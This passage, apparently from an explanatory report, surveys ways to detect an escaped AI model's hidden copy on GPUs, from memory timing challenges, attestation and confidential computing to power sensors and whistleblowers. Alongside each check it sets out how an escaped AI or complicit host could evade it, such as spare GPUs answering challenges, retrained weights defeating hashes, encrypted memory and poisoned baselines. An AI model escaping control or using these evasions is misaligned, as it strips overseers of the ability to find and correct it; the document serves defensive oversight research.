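Memory could be a tighter constraint than time. Suppose each of the insurer's servers has eight H200s and the chatbot uses 500 GB of their memory. That leaves 628 GB, which is too little for a copy of Mistral Large 4. The copy could instead replace the chatbot and answer customers itself, but inference verification would probably expose it.

A 400 GB model would fit in the free memory, so the auditor also needs to check that this memory is unused. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes filling part of a GPU's memory with random data. The auditor sends a new number at unpredictable moments, and the GPU has to combine it with the stored data and return the result. If somebody has moved the data to the computer's slower ordinary memory to make room for something else, the reply should arrive late.

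Monfared and colleagues describe these timings as indicators rather than proof. Their test can distinguish between types of GPU but not between two GPUs of the same type, so an undeclared spare could answer the challenge in place of the declared GPU. Memory checks also help much less if the hidden AI is the same model the company openly runs, because its weights are already loaded. This overlap is most likely at the model's own developer, where the hidden copy would be the kind of rogue internal deployment that Redwood Research worries about.

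### Proving which software is running

Attestation could show whether the insurer's servers are running an unexpected program. A chip that supports attestation contains a secret key installed at the factory. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, and the chip signs the list of hashes. The insurer can compare the signed list with the hashes of approved programs.

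Checking files against a signed list works best on machines with a fixed job. A cloud customer can run almost anything, and an escaped copy might use the same free inference program as thousands of honest companies. The suspicious part is the weight file, so the list would have to include that file's hash, and developers would have to tell cloud companies which hashes to look for. The copy could still get past this check if further training had changed its weights.

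A report made when the machine starts also can't show whether an intruder took over a program an hour later. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend investing in more robust attestation of running software, mainly to support agent identifiers.

Monfared and colleagues note that attestation tools can verify where a workload came from and that it is isolated from others, but not how it uses the GPU. Current GPUs don't keep a tamper-proof record of how they are used. Researchers have also found cheap ways to break Nvidia's protections, and Nvidia says it doesn't try to defend against advanced physical attacks. An attestation report is therefore better evidence when the machine is in a well-guarded data centre than when it is in the suspect's own building.

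### Confidential computing and privacy

Confidential computing keeps a customer's data and code encrypted in memory, so even the cloud company's administrators can't read them. A hospital might use it to protect patient records from a dishonest employee of the cloud company or a hacker who breaks into its systems. An escaped copy of an AI could rent the same protection for its own data and code.

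The cloud company then couldn't search the machine's memory for the missing weights. Police with a warrant might copy the memory and get only encrypted data. The company would still see the payments, the power use, and how much data the machine exchanged with each address, but these might look normal.

The same technology could let honest customers clear themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* explains that a customer can use it to prove a particular fact about a workload without revealing anything else. In principle, a small program inside the protected machine could compare the customer's weights with those of the missing model and report only whether they were similar. Unlike a hash, this comparison could still work after some further training. The developer would presumably supply a compact summary of the missing weights, because sending the weights themselves to a suspect's machine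 would risk exposing them.

Nobody appears to have built such a check to find an escaped AI. Cloud companies would have to require it for large GPU rentals, because an escaped AI would be unlikely to volunteer for it. Customers would have to trust whoever wrote the check, and some honest ones would object to an outside program examining their most valuable file, even if it reported only yes or no.

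Zero-knowledge proofs offer stronger privacy because they prove mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing anything else about it. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes (2,646 seconds) to produce a proof for each token from a fairly small model. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer would take about 15 days.

Inference verification has its own privacy problem, because it needs a log of every prompt and answer. The auditor's server could rerun them automatically and show staff only a score, but the log could still leak, or a court could order the company to hand it over. Some business customers have logging switched off for this reason, which leaves their accounts outside the audit. A company could reduce the risk by auditing a sample each day and deleting the rest soon afterwards, but investigators who first suspected an escape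 months later would then have much less to search.

### What works against an unwilling host?

A cloud company or an insurer would presumably want to know that it was hosting an escaped AI, and could cooperate if asked. But the founder of the translation agency might already know and want to hide it.

| Check | What the host has to provide | What happens if the host resists |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning answers | A complete log, with the seeds and the model | It fails, except for some tests of public services |
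| Accounting for GPU time | A full list of GPUs and trustworthy meters | It misses any GPU that isn't on the list |
| Memory challenge | Permission to run the auditor's program | An undeclared GPU could answer instead |
| Attestation | Suitable chips and their signed reports | The host can refuse, or attack the hardware |
| Power sensor | Access to the cables | Inspectors have to install the sensor and guard it |
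| Reports from staff | Nothing | It works if somebody knows and is willing to talk |

Karvonen and colleagues ran a small test that didn't need the host's help. They sent questions to companies offering the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, with random sampling turned off, and compared the answers with those from their own trusted copy. Anyone can run this test on a public service if the model's weights are public. But it shows only which model is answering the tester, not what else the GPUs are doing.

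Even when inspectors have their own sensor, a dishonest host could slip some training into the baseline recordings. In Kimpson's experiment, adding about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one kind of hidden training. The detector still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with undisguised training would have thought it was working.

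Inspectors also have to know where to go. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of them to specific facilities. A data centre is easiest to recognise from outside by its cooling equipment, but about 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling, and the agency has only sixteen GPUs.

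The remaining option is to rely on people to report the AI. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the methods closest to being ready, because they need no new technology, but say that their success depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A secret project with thousands of chips needs a lot of staff, any of whom might talk. At the translation agency, perhaps only the founder knows about the AI, and the translators might not realise that there is anything to report. If they had never met the technical director, they would probably assume that he worked from home.
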